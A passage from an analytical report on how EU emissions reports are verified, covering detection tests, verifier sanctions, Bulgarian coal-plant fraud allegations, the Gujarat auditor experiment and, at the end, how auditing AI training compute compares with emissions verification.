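Each country also compiles a national inventory of its greenhouse gas emissions, which researchers can compare with the verified reports. But the two are often connected, which makes the inventory a weaker independent check. For example, Austrian law, as published by JUSLINE, requires operators to supply extra information when international reviewers of the inventory ask for it, so that the emissions reports are consistent with the inventory.

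Even a comparison with an independent inventory could reveal only widespread understatement, not one plant's mistake. If national fuel statistics were accurate to within 2%, the margin of error for a country whose plants emit 60 million tonnes would be 1.2 million tonnes, 24 times the flare error.

Pollutant registers let officials compare each plant's reported CO2 with its other emissions. If a plant's nitrogen oxides rise while its reported CO2 falls, an official has a reason to ask why. But the same operator usually reports both figures, so a boiler missing from one may be missing from the other. A new filter can also change the ratio between them even when both figures are correct.

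Statistical tests can detect odd patterns in reported figures. For example, Benford's law predicts that about 30% of figures start with the digit 1 in many datasets whose values vary widely. Invented figures often break this pattern. But if every operator underreported its emissions by 3%, the pattern would remain, because multiplying all the figures by the same number does not change it. The test is therefore better at detecting invented figures than the small, steady understatement that would be hardest for a verifier to notice.

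Another test is to check whether unusually many plants report emissions just below a threshold, such as the 25,000 tonnes a year under which lighter rules on site visits can apply. A cluster there would be suspicious, but some plants may really have cut their emissions to stay below the threshold. The test would also miss most operators who cheat, since they would have no reason to aim for a threshold.

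### Accidents or systematic understatement?

The Dutch evidence points mostly to small accidental errors, with an occasional large one. Inspectors found both overstated and understated emissions, and many of the problems came from poor controls. If operators had routinely hidden several percent of their emissions, a specialised authority that visits about 60 sites a year should have found much more than 20,000 tonnes. A steady understatement of 1% or less is harder to rule out, because most of the checks rely on operators' own records and meters.

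We could learn more if NEa published the direction of the errors. If errors in both directions were equally likely, 15 or more out of 20 would favour the operator only about 2% of the time. Such a result would not prove cheating, though, because an honest operator is more likely to double-check a high figure, which would cost it money, than a low one. The accidental errors left in its report will therefore tend to be understatements.

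The Netherlands is also a favourable case because it has a single specialised authority, NEa, which said it analysed every report in detail in 2024. NEa wants to find out how its supervision compares with that of other countries, and notes that some use specialists while others use inspectors with many duties. Authorities elsewhere may have similar results in their annual reports or files. Until someone compares them, the Dutch error rate should not be applied to countries that check much less.

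The evidence is thin for several sectors even within the Netherlands. The 20,000-tonne figure isn't broken down by industry, so it doesn't show whether errors are more common in steel or chemicals than in power generation. Small gas-fired plants get few visits. De Vries and colleagues left airlines and shipping out of their analysis, and NEa says shipping companies are still learning the rules. Companies in the main system made relatively many errors in its first years, so the Dutch figure is probably too optimistic for shipping.

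Biomass leaves a different kind of gap in verification. Operators do not have to surrender allowances for emissions from biomass that meets the EU's sustainability rules, and they use certificates from private schemes to prove that it does. Measuring CO2 by satellite or in the chimney cannot show whether a certificate is valid. NEa has no powers outside the Netherlands, and it says its own investigation of wood pellets from Malaysia showed how vulnerable this kind of private certification is.

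## Complaints, sanctions and fraud cases involving verifiers

An authority that finds a large error in an approved emissions report can correct the figure and fine the operator, but it cannot suspend the verifier. Only the national accreditation body can do that, and it rarely does. For 2024, countries reported one suspended verifier, two with narrowed accreditation, and none that lost accreditation.

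### From a bad verification to a sanction

Suppose the authority inspects the paper mill in September 2026 and finds a boiler that emits 15,000 tonnes a year. The mill left the boiler out of its report for 2025, which the verifier approved. The authority reports this to the accreditation body. If the information shows that the verifier broke the rules, Article 73 of Regulation 2018/2067 requires the accreditation body to treat it as a complaint.

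A verifier can follow every rule and still miss a boiler, because it gives reasonable assurance, not certainty. The accreditation body therefore has to establish whether the verifier broke a rule, for example by not checking on its site visit which equipment belonged to the plant. Under Article 62 it has three months to hear the verifier, decide whether the complaint is valid, act on it and reply. Operators and other interested parties can complain too, so a campaign group could start the process.

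The accreditation body can read the verifier's files, which should show where the verifier's staff went and which data they sampled, and it can watch the same staff at their next job. Article 52 allows an extraordinary assessment at any time, so the body does not have to wait for its yearly visit. If the verifier works abroad, Article 50 lets the body ask its counterpart there to do the checks.

Article 54 then sets out what the accreditation body can or must do.

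| What the accreditation body establishes | Consequence |
| --- | --- |
| The verifier does not meet the regulation's requirements | The body may suspend, withdraw or narrow the accreditation |
| A serious breach, repeated and persistent failures, or a breach of the body's own conditions | It must suspend or narrow the accreditation |
| The verifier did not fix the cause of a suspension, or deliberately gave false information or hid information | It must withdraw the accreditation |
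| A court has found a senior manager, or an employee who works on verifications, guilty of fraud | It must withdraw the accreditation |

The article does not define a serious breach, so a lot depends on the accreditation body's judgement. It also does not provide for fines. The 2012 regulation had almost the same provision in Article 53 (*Administrative measures*), so a lack of powers does not explain why sanctions have been rare.

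A sanction takes effect as soon as the accreditation body notifies the verifier. The verifier can appeal, and each country sets its own appeal procedure. The accreditation body must lift a suspension once it is confident that the verifier meets the rules again.

The timing of a complaint matters because verifiers do much of their work just before the reporting deadline. If the authority complains in September 2026, the accreditation body must respond by December, and a verifier suspended by then could not approve any reports for 2026. If the authority finds the boiler in January 2027 instead, the response may not come until April, after the verifier has signed another year's reports.

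A suspension in February would also hurt innocent operators, who would have to find a new verifier by 31 March. The 94 accredited verifiers serve 8,704 installations, an average of roughly 90 each. An accreditation body may therefore prefer to demand better training or procedures, even when the breach would justify a suspension.

When a verifier is sanctioned, Article 72 requires the accreditation body to inform the authorities and accreditation bodies of every country where the verifier works, so they should learn of the sanction quickly. Article 76 requires a public database that includes sanctions, but does not expressly require the database to give the reasons for them.

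### Reports the verifier has already approved

A suspension does not by itself cancel the verifier's earlier approvals. Article 3 defines a verifier as a body that holds accreditation when it issues its report, and Article 54 does not require anyone to reopen reports issued before the sanction.

Annex II requires verifiers to have a process for issuing a revised verification report when an error is found later. For the paper mill, the firm that missed the boiler could also check the correction. The authority can instead estimate the mill's emissions itself. But the verifier's other clients, about 90 on average, would keep their approved figures unless the authority chose to re-check them. If the verifier missed the boiler because it never tours plants properly, some of those figures are probably wrong too.

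### Complaints and sanctions in 2024

Ten of the 30 countries in the European Commission's annex for 2024 reported at least one complaint, breach or sanction.

| Country | Accredited verifiers | Active foreign verifiers | Complaints | Breaches reported in the information exchange | Sanctions or reductions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spain | 6 | 3 | 21 | – | – |
| Denmark | 3 | 2 | 14 | – | 1 narrower accreditation |
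| Germany | 17 | – | 8 | – | – |
| Romania | 5 | 2 | 2 | – | 1 suspension |
| Croatia | 3 | 1 | – | 23 | – |
| Finland | 4 | 1 | – | 17 | – |
| Bulgaria | 3 | 3 | – | 6 | – |
| Ireland | – | 5 | – | 2 | – |
| Norway | 3 | 2 | – | 2 | – |
| France | 5 | 1 | – | – | 1 narrower accreditation |
| All 30 countries | 94 | 58 | 45 | 50 | 3 |

The verifier numbers are for installations, and the count of 58 foreign verifiers includes some firms more than once. The annex does not show whether the three sanctioned verifiers worked on installations or airlines. If all three worked on installations, about 3% of accredited verifiers lost some or all of their accreditation, at least temporarily. With so few cases, one or two more the next year would not be a meaningful trend.

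Countries seem to have understood the questions differently. When an authority reports a breach, the accreditation body must treat it as a complaint, so many of the 50 breaches should also count as complaints. Yet no country reported both breaches and complaints. Some countries probably recorded as breaches the same kind of problem that others recorded as complaints.

Spain and Denmark made 35 of the 45 complaints although they accredit only nine of the 94 verifiers. This is more likely because their authorities complain more readily or keep better records than because their verifiers are unusually bad. Denmark also resolved 36 complaints from earlier years. Some of them may have taken a long time to resolve, or Denmark may have reported the resolutions late.

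A rejected report is one of the clearest reasons to ask whether a verifier did its job. Yet none of the four countries that rejected verified reports in 2024 (France, Poland, Lithuania and Belgium) listed a complaint about a verifier or a breach by one. Some of the rejections may have had nothing to do with the verifier, and a complaint about a foreign verifier might appear under another country.

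Most of the breaches led to no sanction because the verifiers corrected them. Countries reported 37 of the 50 as resolved by the time they answered. The other 13 were all in Finland, which had also resolved 20 older ones. A breach can be as small as a late notification, and suspending a verifier for that would be excessive. The annex does not show how serious the breaches were or how many complaints accreditation bodies upheld.

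### Accreditations that verifiers give up

Even a count of three sanctions may be too high, because an accreditation body must also suspend, withdraw or narrow an accreditation when the verifier asks for it. For example, a verifier that has lost its only aluminium client might drop that sector to save fees. The verifiers could have requested the Danish and French reductions themselves, since the annex does not give reasons.

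Public lists covering all types of accreditation suggest that voluntary exits are common. FPS Economy, the Belgian economics ministry, marks six of seven consecutive changes from September and October 2025 as voluntary. In one case, an inspection body had transferred its work to another company. None of the seven was an emissions verifier, so this is only a rough guide. In Spain, ENAC's *Suspensions and withdrawals* leaves out voluntary suspensions that affect only part of an accreditation, so counts from different national lists are not comparable.

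A voluntary exit can also hide poor work. A verifier that expects to lose its accreditation can give it up first or let its five-year certificate expire. To detect this, researchers would need to know whether the accreditation body had an open complaint about the verifier when it left.

### Suspicious figures at Bulgarian coal plants

The most detailed public case concerns Bobov Dol and Brikel, two coal-fired power stations in Bulgaria. *Bulgarian Coal Magnate’s Plants May Have Saved Around 30M Euros* (2021), an investigation by the journalists' network OCCRP, looked at their emission factors. An emission factor is the amount of CO2 a fuel releases per unit of energy, and large plants are supposed to base it on laboratory analysis. The table compares the plants' factors with those Bulgaria's environment agency gives for the same types of coal, in tonnes of CO2 per terajoule.

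| Plant and year | Reported factor | Agency's factor | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bobov Dol, 2018–20 | Below 80 | 96.1 to 104.2, depending on the mix of coal | At least 17% |
| Brikel, 2018 | 90.5 | 104.2 | 13% |
| Brikel, 2019 | 79.5 | 104.2 | 24% |
| Brikel, 2020 | 76.2 | 104.2 | 27% |

If the agency's factors were right for this coal, all these differences were far above the materiality threshold of 2% or 5%. The verifier could have noticed them without visiting the plants, because checking a plant's factor against the standard one takes a few minutes. OCCRP estimated that the two plants had saved between €26.6 million and €32.2 million.

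Both plants denied their figures were wrong. Brikel's director said the plant had switched to more enriched coal and that independent accredited laboratories had supplied the data. The switch seems a weak explanation, because enriching coal mostly removes ash, which raises the energy in each tonne much more than it changes the CO2 per unit of energy. Only the laboratory samples could settle the question. Bobov Dol's director told OCCRP that the emissions report came from the verification company, although operators are responsible for producing it.

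In early 2019, the plants replaced their verifier of about ten years, Green and Fair, with a new company called GMI Verify. Its 27-year-old owner had founded it in August 2018, and reporters found no evidence that she had worked in verification before. Within five months, the company had contracts with 12 Bulgarian plants. OCCRP linked all 12 to the businessman Hristo Kovachki, though public records do not prove that he owns them. His spokespeople declined to comment, and the owner of GMI Verify did not respond to OCCRP.

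If OCCRP is right about the 12 plants, GMI Verify could have lost most or all of its income by refusing to approve one client's report. Losing its accreditation would have cost it as much, but that was a threat only if somebody was likely to pursue a complaint. The reporters also found that the verifier's lawyer had worked as a manager at Brikel. Article 43 of the regulation treats shared management or staff as a conflict of interest, but it is unclear whether this past job would count.

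This case resembles that of the Italian plant that changed verifiers before 2010, but the evidence that the reports were wrong is much stronger. A later estimate makes it less clear that the new verifier was the cause. *Under the protection of the institutions*, published by the environmental group Za Zemiata in February 2023, summarises an expert's comparison of the data that five plants had given to different authorities. According to the expert, the plants left out 1,957,682 tonnes of CO2 between 2017 and 2021 and saved about €75 million.

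At Bobov Dol, the expert found no missing emissions for 2017 but 206,545 missing tonnes for 2018, the first year that GMI Verify checked, according to OCCRP. But at a heating plant in Pernik, an estimated 180,110 tonnes were already missing for 2017, before GMI Verify existed. If these estimates are right, the change of verifier explains at most part of the missing emissions.

The two investigations roughly agree on Bobov Dol and Brikel. Za Zemiata's figures for 2018 to 2020 add up to about 915,000 tonnes, which would have cost around €23 million at the allowance prices OCCRP used, somewhat below OCCRP's own estimate. This agreement only modestly supports either figure, because both investigations relied on the plants' public data and on assumptions about normal coal.

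Other discrepancies don't depend on the coal's properties. The plants reported burning less fuel in their emissions reports than in their reports to the energy regulator. In another case, a plant's fuel data implied that its boilers were 337% efficient, which is physically impossible. Two of the conflicting sets of reports went to the same directorate of the environment agency, so officials there could have compared them.

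### Who noticed, and what happened next

Peter Seizov, a consultant working with the agency, told OCCRP that he had left the plants' emission factors out when he calculated Bulgaria's national averages, because he considered them outliers. The same factors still determined how many allowances the plants had to surrender.

OCCRP asked the Bulgarian authorities who was responsible. The head of the environment agency said her agency did not directly check the accuracy of emissions figures, and accepted them if they came from an accredited laboratory and a verifier had approved the report. She said the accreditation body was responsible for overseeing the laboratories. The head of the accreditation body first referred the journalists to the environment agency, then promised to look into the matter.

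In March 2022, eight months after the investigation appeared, the accreditation body extended the range of work that GMI Verify could do, according to Za Zemiata. The accreditation body may have examined the allegations and found no breach. But when Za Zemiata asked the institutions about discrepancies in the plants' reports, they mentioned only occasional fines for operators of a few thousand leva (1,000 leva is about €500).

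The European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO), which investigates crimes against the EU budget, announced in 2023 that it was investigating a private verifier (EPPO, *Bulgaria*). It alleged that the company had knowingly submitted false data since 2017 so that Bulgarian power and heating plants could under-declare their emissions. More than 150 police officers searched sites in 11 cities, and investigators had interviewed over 70 witnesses. The sites included coal-fired power plants, according to bne IntelliNews' *Bulgarian police raid coal-fired power plants in EPPO fraud probe*.

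EPPO did not name the verifier. Its allegations go back to the year before GMI Verify was founded, so the announcement should not be read as an accusation against that company, and the dates alone do not identify another verifier. *Environment Minister*, a report by the Bulgarian news agency BTA, later quoted the caretaker environment minister as saying the results were pending. She had headed the environment agency when OCCRP asked it about the coal plants. EPPO does not appear to have announced an indictment or conviction since, so its claims remain allegations.

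If they are true, the falsification lasted about six years, and the accreditation body's yearly checks failed several times to stop it. One case cannot show how well yearly supervision works in general, because the public rarely learns of frauds that supervisors stop early.

The accreditation body would not have to wait for a conviction before acting. It must withdraw a verifier's accreditation if it establishes that the verifier deliberately gave false information, and for a serious breach it must at least suspend the accreditation or reduce its scope. Intent is hard to prove without the phones and documents that the prosecutors seized, but an implausible emission factor in an approved report is enough to justify an extraordinary assessment.

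Bulgaria's answers for 2024 show little sign of stricter checks after the raids. It analysed 10% of installations' reports in detail and rejected none, and it was not among the 18 countries that listed inspections of plants. But it reported six breaches by verifiers, all resolved, and no sanctions. In September 2025, Greenpeace Bulgaria and Za Zemiata said they would complain to the Commission that the authorities were failing to enforce environmental law at four coal plants, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Environmentalists warn EU that Bulgaria ignores coal plants breaching pollution rules* (2025). Because the complaint is about the authorities, it is not separate evidence against any verifier.

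### An allegation in Romania

Europe.Table's *Romania* (2025) reports an allegation that Oltenia, a state-owned Romanian electricity company, under-reported its power plants' CO2 for years and avoided about €250 million in allowance costs. At an illustrative price of €70 per allowance, that would be about 3.6 million tonnes of unreported CO2, almost twice Za Zemiata's estimate for the five Bulgarian plants.

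Each yearly report needed a verifier's approval, so if the allegation is true, one or more verifiers either missed the understatement or went along with it. Romania also reported the only suspension of a verifier in 2024, but there is no public evidence connecting it to this case, and the suspended firm may never have worked for Oltenia.

### Few failures or little pursuit?

Sanctions could be rare because verifiers seldom do seriously bad work, because nobody notices when they do, or because the people who notice don't pursue it. The number of sanctions doesn't show which explanation is right, but a record of what happened at each step, from detection to sanction, could.

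Suppose, with invented figures, that authorities thoroughly re-check 300 randomly chosen reports and find material errors in 12. In six of those 12 cases the verifier broke a rule. The authority reports three of the six to the accreditation body, which suspends one verifier. In this example, verifiers broke the rules and missed a material error in 2% of reports, so serious failures are uncommon. But authorities reported only half of these failures, and accreditation bodies suspended the verifier in only a third of the cases reported to them. The EU currently publishes the number of suspensions but not most of the other figures.

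The Dutch evidence suggests that serious failures are uncommon, at least where a specialised authority checks reports closely. Dutch inspectors usually find only small errors, and even the large flare error appears to have been an accident. The Netherlands listed no complaints, breaches or sanctions for 2024.

In Bulgaria, by contrast, the suspicious emission factors were public, at least one expert had already excluded them as implausible, and journalists had named the plants and the verifier. None of this led to a publicly known sanction against the verifier. The plants may have an innocent explanation, but the accreditation body should have published a response to factors this far from the norm. The lack of action seems to have resulted more from each institution expecting another to act than from a failure to notice the problem.

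The 2024 statistics suggest that Bulgaria is not the only country that does little to pursue problems with verifiers, because four others rejected verified reports without listing any complaint about a verifier. The known fraud cases don't show that fraud is common among the other 8,000 or so installations, since journalists and prosecutors choose cases that look serious. The low number of sanctions is probably mostly deserved for ordinary verifiers in well-supervised countries, but it is very weak evidence of good work where authorities rarely inspect plants and accept any figure that a verifier has approved.

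## Experiments on who chooses and pays the auditor

Some European cases, such as the Italian plant that changed its verifier, suggest that auditors may be lenient when the companies they audit choose and pay them. But nearly every operator in the EU ETS chooses and pays its own verifier, so there is no group to compare them with. Testing whether this arrangement causes leniency requires changing it for some companies, keeping it for others, and checking the accuracy of the audits in both groups. Four economists did this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

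### The usual arrangement in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with a high potential for pollution to have a yearly environmental audit. Under the original system, each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, whose staff visited three times a year to sample the plant's smoke and waste water. The firm sent its report to the plant and to the state regulator.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes safeguards that were strict on paper. Audit teams needed technical degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, a stricter rule than the EU's, which rotates only lead auditors. The regulator could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports and void its reports on other plants.

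Auditors charged so little that many seemed not to be doing the work. Sampling and laboratory tests for a typical textile plant should have cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800 at the time), but plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for the whole audit. The regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it reviewed most of them only as a formality.

### What the experiment changed

The sample was all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that were subject to these private audits. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

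- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the sampling and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditor's readings. They arrived unannounced, typically 10 days after the audit, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

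Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants that were still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare auditors' figures with independent measurements in both groups. No European source provides such measurements.

### False reports and actual pollution

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but the re-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

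The pattern was similar across all the pollutants. The table gives the shares implied by the estimates of Duflo and colleagues.

| Rules | Readings within the limit, according to re-checks | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old | 56% | 85% | 29 points |
| New | 62% | 67% | 5 points |

The new rules therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but did not end them. For particles in smoke, 39% of auditors' readings under the new rules were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks.

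Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when it audited a plant under the new rules. These firms knew how to measure pollution and chose when to report it honestly, so better auditors do not explain the difference.

The effect on actual pollution is less certain. About six months after the last audit, average pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 0.4. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference, and limiting the influence of the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the economists' research network, reports a 28% reduction in air and water pollutants. Nearly all of the reduction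 was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The share of readings within the limits hardly changed either. More accurate audits mostly led the dirtiest plants to cut their pollution, and these were the plants the regulator was most likely to act against. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than 10 times the limit, but in under 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

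### Which part did the work?

Every plant under the new rules got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Testing all the combinations of four parts would have meant splitting the plants into 16 groups of about 30, too few in each for useful estimates. The parts also probably depend on one another.

| Part | How it could help | Why it might fail alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
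| Random assignment | The plant cannot replace a strict auditor | If the fee is too low, the auditor still skips samples |
| Fixed fee from a central fund | The auditor's income does not depend on pleasing the plant | The auditor can keep the extra money and invent the readings |
| Random re-checks | False readings become risky | The plant can still look for a lenient auditor |
| Bonus for accuracy | Careful work pays better | It needs re-checks to measure accuracy |

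There is some evidence on individual parts of the new rules. Readings reported under those rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, while readings under the old rules stayed flat. This suggests that the bonus helped, assuming that nothing else changed at the new year. Auditors working under the old rules also became more accurate after a surprise re-check of one of their plants, which is tentative evidence that re-checks have an effect even when the plant chooses and pays the auditor.

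A European authority copying the reform could start random re-checks without taking away the operator's choice of verifier, but random assignment would need a change in the law. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, along with a fixed fee that plants pay. J-PAL gives no figures on how accurate audits have been since then.

### Payment, familiarity and experience in factory audits

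A much larger set of audits gives a rough idea of the effect of payment alone. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One company carried out all the audits, usually because a brand wanted its suppliers checked, and either the brand or the supplier paid.

Auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid, about 5.9 instead of 6.5. The researchers compared audits of the same factory, so the result does not simply reflect better factories paying for themselves. They also learned in interviews that the brand nearly always decided who paid, for reasons unrelated to the factory's record. But nobody re-checked these factories, so it is unclear how many violations the auditors missed in either case.

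The 8% is much smaller than the 80% in Gujarat, though the two figures measure different things. One reason for the gap may be that all the factory audits came from the same company, so the data cannot show what happens when a supplier replaces a strict firm with a lenient one. Another may be that the Gujarat reform changed much more than who paid the auditor. If who pays has only a modest effect, paying verifiers through a public fund while operators still choose them might achieve little.

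Short and colleagues also found 4% fewer violations when someone on the team had audited the factory before. This somewhat supports the EU's rotation of lead auditors, although the rest of the team can return. The effect is modest, and rotation has a drawback if it replaces people who know a complicated plant with people who don't.

Experience as an auditor seems to matter more than either payment or familiarity. Teams reported more violations the longer their longest-serving member had worked at the auditing company, though the increase shrank with each year. The published coefficients imply roughly 20% more violations for a team whose longest-serving member had five years there instead of one. Each extra training course was associated with another 0.14 violations, while a graduate degree made no clear difference. An accreditation body that wants verifiers to find more errors should probably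 consider a team's experience and training at least as much as how long its members have known the client.

### Evidence from greenhouse gas verifiers

In Beijing's pilot carbon market, the city government assigned and paid verifiers for the first three years, then made companies pay for the verification of their 2015 emissions. *Integrity of firms' emissions reporting in China's early carbon markets* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compared the emissions that 403 organisations reported with the figures that verifiers approved.

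The average difference fell from 17% for 2012 to 4% for 2014. It stayed at 4% for 2015, when companies paid the verifiers. Companies that had received unfavourable results were no more likely to change verifier, and those that changed did not tend to pick lenient ones. The researchers found no evidence of collusion.

This is encouraging but weak evidence that it doesn't matter who pays the verifier. It covers only one year after the change, and nobody independently remeasured the emissions. A small difference between the reported and approved figures can mean that the company reported well or that the verifier accepted whatever it received. If all verifiers had become slightly more lenient once companies paid them, comparing companies that switched with those that stayed would not have revealed it.

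The same data show that the choice of verifier can matter a lot. Switching from the verifier with the largest market share to one of the stricter ones would have shifted the result against the company by an estimated six percentage points, which is more than the EU's 5% materiality threshold for most installations. The estimate comes from a new system in which companies were still learning the rules, so European verifiers may well agree more closely.

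Zhang and colleagues still recommended that governments or international bodies pay verifiers in the early years, and considered government re-checks essential if companies pay them. Later events in China support their caution. By 2022, officials had publicly named verifiers that were guilty of misconduct, according to Dialogue Earth's *Better data key to success of China carbon market*.

Some American rules go further than the EU's by requiring a change of the whole verification firm. California requires companies to change their greenhouse gas verifier every six years, as Short and colleagues note. The Washington Administrative Code's *Requirements for offset verification services* allows the same verifier to check a carbon offset project for at most six of any nine consecutive reporting periods. Nobody appears to have measured whether either rule makes verification more accurate.

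### Would the Gujarat result hold in Europe?

The Gujarat findings may not apply to the EU, because Gujarat's auditors worked under much weaker supervision. EU accreditation bodies assess verifiers every year, while Gujarat's regulator barely looked at the reports it received. An EU verifier that invented readings for most of its clients would struggle to hide it from a competent assessor.

But Gujarat's oversight was stronger in some respects. Its regulator inspected nearly 80% of the plants in the year before the experiment and cut off the utilities of about 10%. In 2014, eleven European countries inspected fewer than 20% of their plants for the EU ETS. Gujarat's auditors also had to be certified, could lose their certification and had to leave a client after three years. The experiment is therefore good evidence that such rules achieve little when nobody checks the auditors' figures.

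The share of false reports in Europe is probably far below 29%, since Dutch inspectors would otherwise have found much larger errors. This limits what a similar reform could gain. Among the 8,704 installations in the EU ETS, an 80% reduction would correct about 140 reports a year if 2% of verified reports were materially wrong, and about 14 if 0.2% were. The percentage reduction could also be smaller in Europe, because changing the auditor's incentives does not help with errors that an honest verifier misses.

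I expect the effect to have the same direction in Europe but not the same size. Operators there still prefer a low emissions figure, choose who checks it and can replace a verifier that causes trouble.

### Reputation and accreditation as a counterweight

Defenders of client payment argue that a verifier has too much to lose by approving a bad report. Refusing may lose it one client, but losing its accreditation would lose it all of them. With *n* equally profitable clients, it can expect to earn more by refusing as long as the chance of losing accreditation over the approval is greater than 1/*n*.

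For a verifier with 90 clients, about the EU average, that chance needs to be only 1.1%, so the argument is quite strong for large verifiers even if sanctions are rare. It is much weaker for a verifier whose clients all belong to one owner, as may have been the case in Bulgaria, because *n* is then effectively 1. It is also weaker if the usual punishment is a suspension. If a suspension costs the verifier a year's profit from every client, while refusing the report costs it five years' profit from one, the necessary chance rises to 5.6%. No country reported withdrawing a verifier's accreditation in 2024, but that does not show what the chance is for a verifier that knowingly approves a false report.

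*What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) used the Gujarat re-checks to test whether the market rewarded honest auditors. It could measure the accuracy of 17 firms working under the old rules. Fifteen reported less pollution than the re-checks found, but the difference was statistically significant for only seven. The firms ranged from unbiased to badly biased, so some honest auditors survived in a market where most plants wanted a low reading.

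Auditors at the 75th percentile of accuracy charged 12% more than those at the 25th, but with so few firms this could be chance. The more accurate auditors' clients also faced about 22% fewer costly penalties. Duflo and colleagues think that cleaner plants hired reputable auditors to show the regulator that they would comply, while dirtier plants used lenient ones. If so, reputation kept some good auditors in business but did little to improve audits at the plants that most needed good ones.

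Carbon offsets are a less favourable example. Developers of offset projects hire auditors that the registries have accredited (Mongabay, *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds*, 2025). Giles and Coglianese (2025) argue in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* that this arrangement cannot guarantee honest credits. According to Slashdot's summary of their findings, *More Than Half of Carbon Credit Auditors Have Signed Off on 'Overclaimed'*, more than half of the currently certified auditors had approved projects that later turned out to overstate their benefits.

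That figure can be high even if few of the projects an auditor approves are bad. If an auditor approves 50 projects and each has a 2% chance of being bad, the chance that at least one is bad is about 64%. Offsets are also harder to audit than a paper mill's emissions, because the auditor has to judge what would have happened without the project. The finding shows that accreditation has not prevented widespread failures, but it doesn't show how many of them happened because the client paid the auditor.

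Verra's *Beyond the Headlines*, a reply from a large offset registry, argues that oversight and accountability matter, not who pays the auditor. Verra has an interest in defending the system, but the argument is partly right. The Gujarat reform made oversight much stronger and also changed who paid the auditor, so its results cannot separate the effects of the two changes. The results also do not support relying on oversight that never compares the auditor's figure with an independent measurement.

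Reputation probably works best when the authority treats clients of careful and careless verifiers differently. In the EU ETS, approval from any accredited verifier has the same legal effect, so an honest operator gains little by paying more for a strict one. The Commission's advice to inspect more clients of doubtful verifiers could change this, because operators who hire reliable verifiers would then face fewer inspections.

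## How auditing training compute compares with verifying emissions

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually stated in floating-point operations (FLOP). Under several laws, this number now determines which models or companies have extra safety duties. The AI developer calculates it from its own records, just as the paper mill calculates its emissions.

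### Two estimates of the same training run

Imagine a developer that trains a language model with 500 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 27 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This gives the first estimate:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × 500 billion × 27 trillion = 8.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

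The second estimate starts from the chips. Suppose the developer runs 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 79 days, or about 6.83 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. Its utilisation, the share of that peak it achieves on average, is only 40% because it spends time waiting for data and for other chips.

compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation = 30,000 × 6.83 million × 989 trillion × 0.4 = 8.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

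Both formulas appear in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), and developers may use either. An auditor should use both, because they rely on mostly different records. If the developer left a third of the tokens out of its figures, the first estimate would fall to 5.4 × 10²⁵, but the second would not change.

| Input | Records an auditor would need | Where judgement enters |
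| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | The model file and its configuration | Whether the model uses all its parameters for every token |
| Tokens | Logs of the data fed to the model | How often the model saw the same data |
| Chips and time | Job logs, cloud bills, chip inventory | Which jobs belonged to this model |
| Peak speed | Manufacturer's specifications | Which number format the chips used |
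| Utilisation | Performance logs from the run | Whether it includes repeated calculations |

Some of these mistakes could be very large. The factor of six works for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. If the imaginary model used only 100 billion of its 500 billion parameters for each token, its compute would be about 1.6 × 10²⁵, a fifth of the first estimate. One of the Commission's examples is a model trained with 164 passes over a dataset of 61 billion tokens. An auditor who checked only the size of that dataset would understate the compute by a factor of 164.

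Utilisation is probably the weakest input in the second formula. The European Commission (2025) assumes 50% in its two hardware examples. If the true value were 35%, the estimate would be over 40% too high. Chips also often repeat calculations to save memory, and developers need not count these repeats. Repeating the whole prediction step raises the number of operations per parameter and token from about six to about eight, so a utilisation figure that includes the repeats overstates training compute by a third.

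### Which computations count

Deciding which computations to count toward a model's total is harder. The Commission tells developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used for fine-tuning, which adjusts a model after its main training, and for generating synthetic data, which is training material written by an AI model. Developers must count the compute used to generate even the synthetic data they discard, unless the data are publicly accessible.

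Suppose a 500-billion-parameter model generated 10 trillion tokens of private synthetic data, and the developer kept one trillion of them for training. At two operations per parameter per token, generating all 10 trillion took 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer that wrongly counted only the tokens it kept would report 10²⁴ FLOP.

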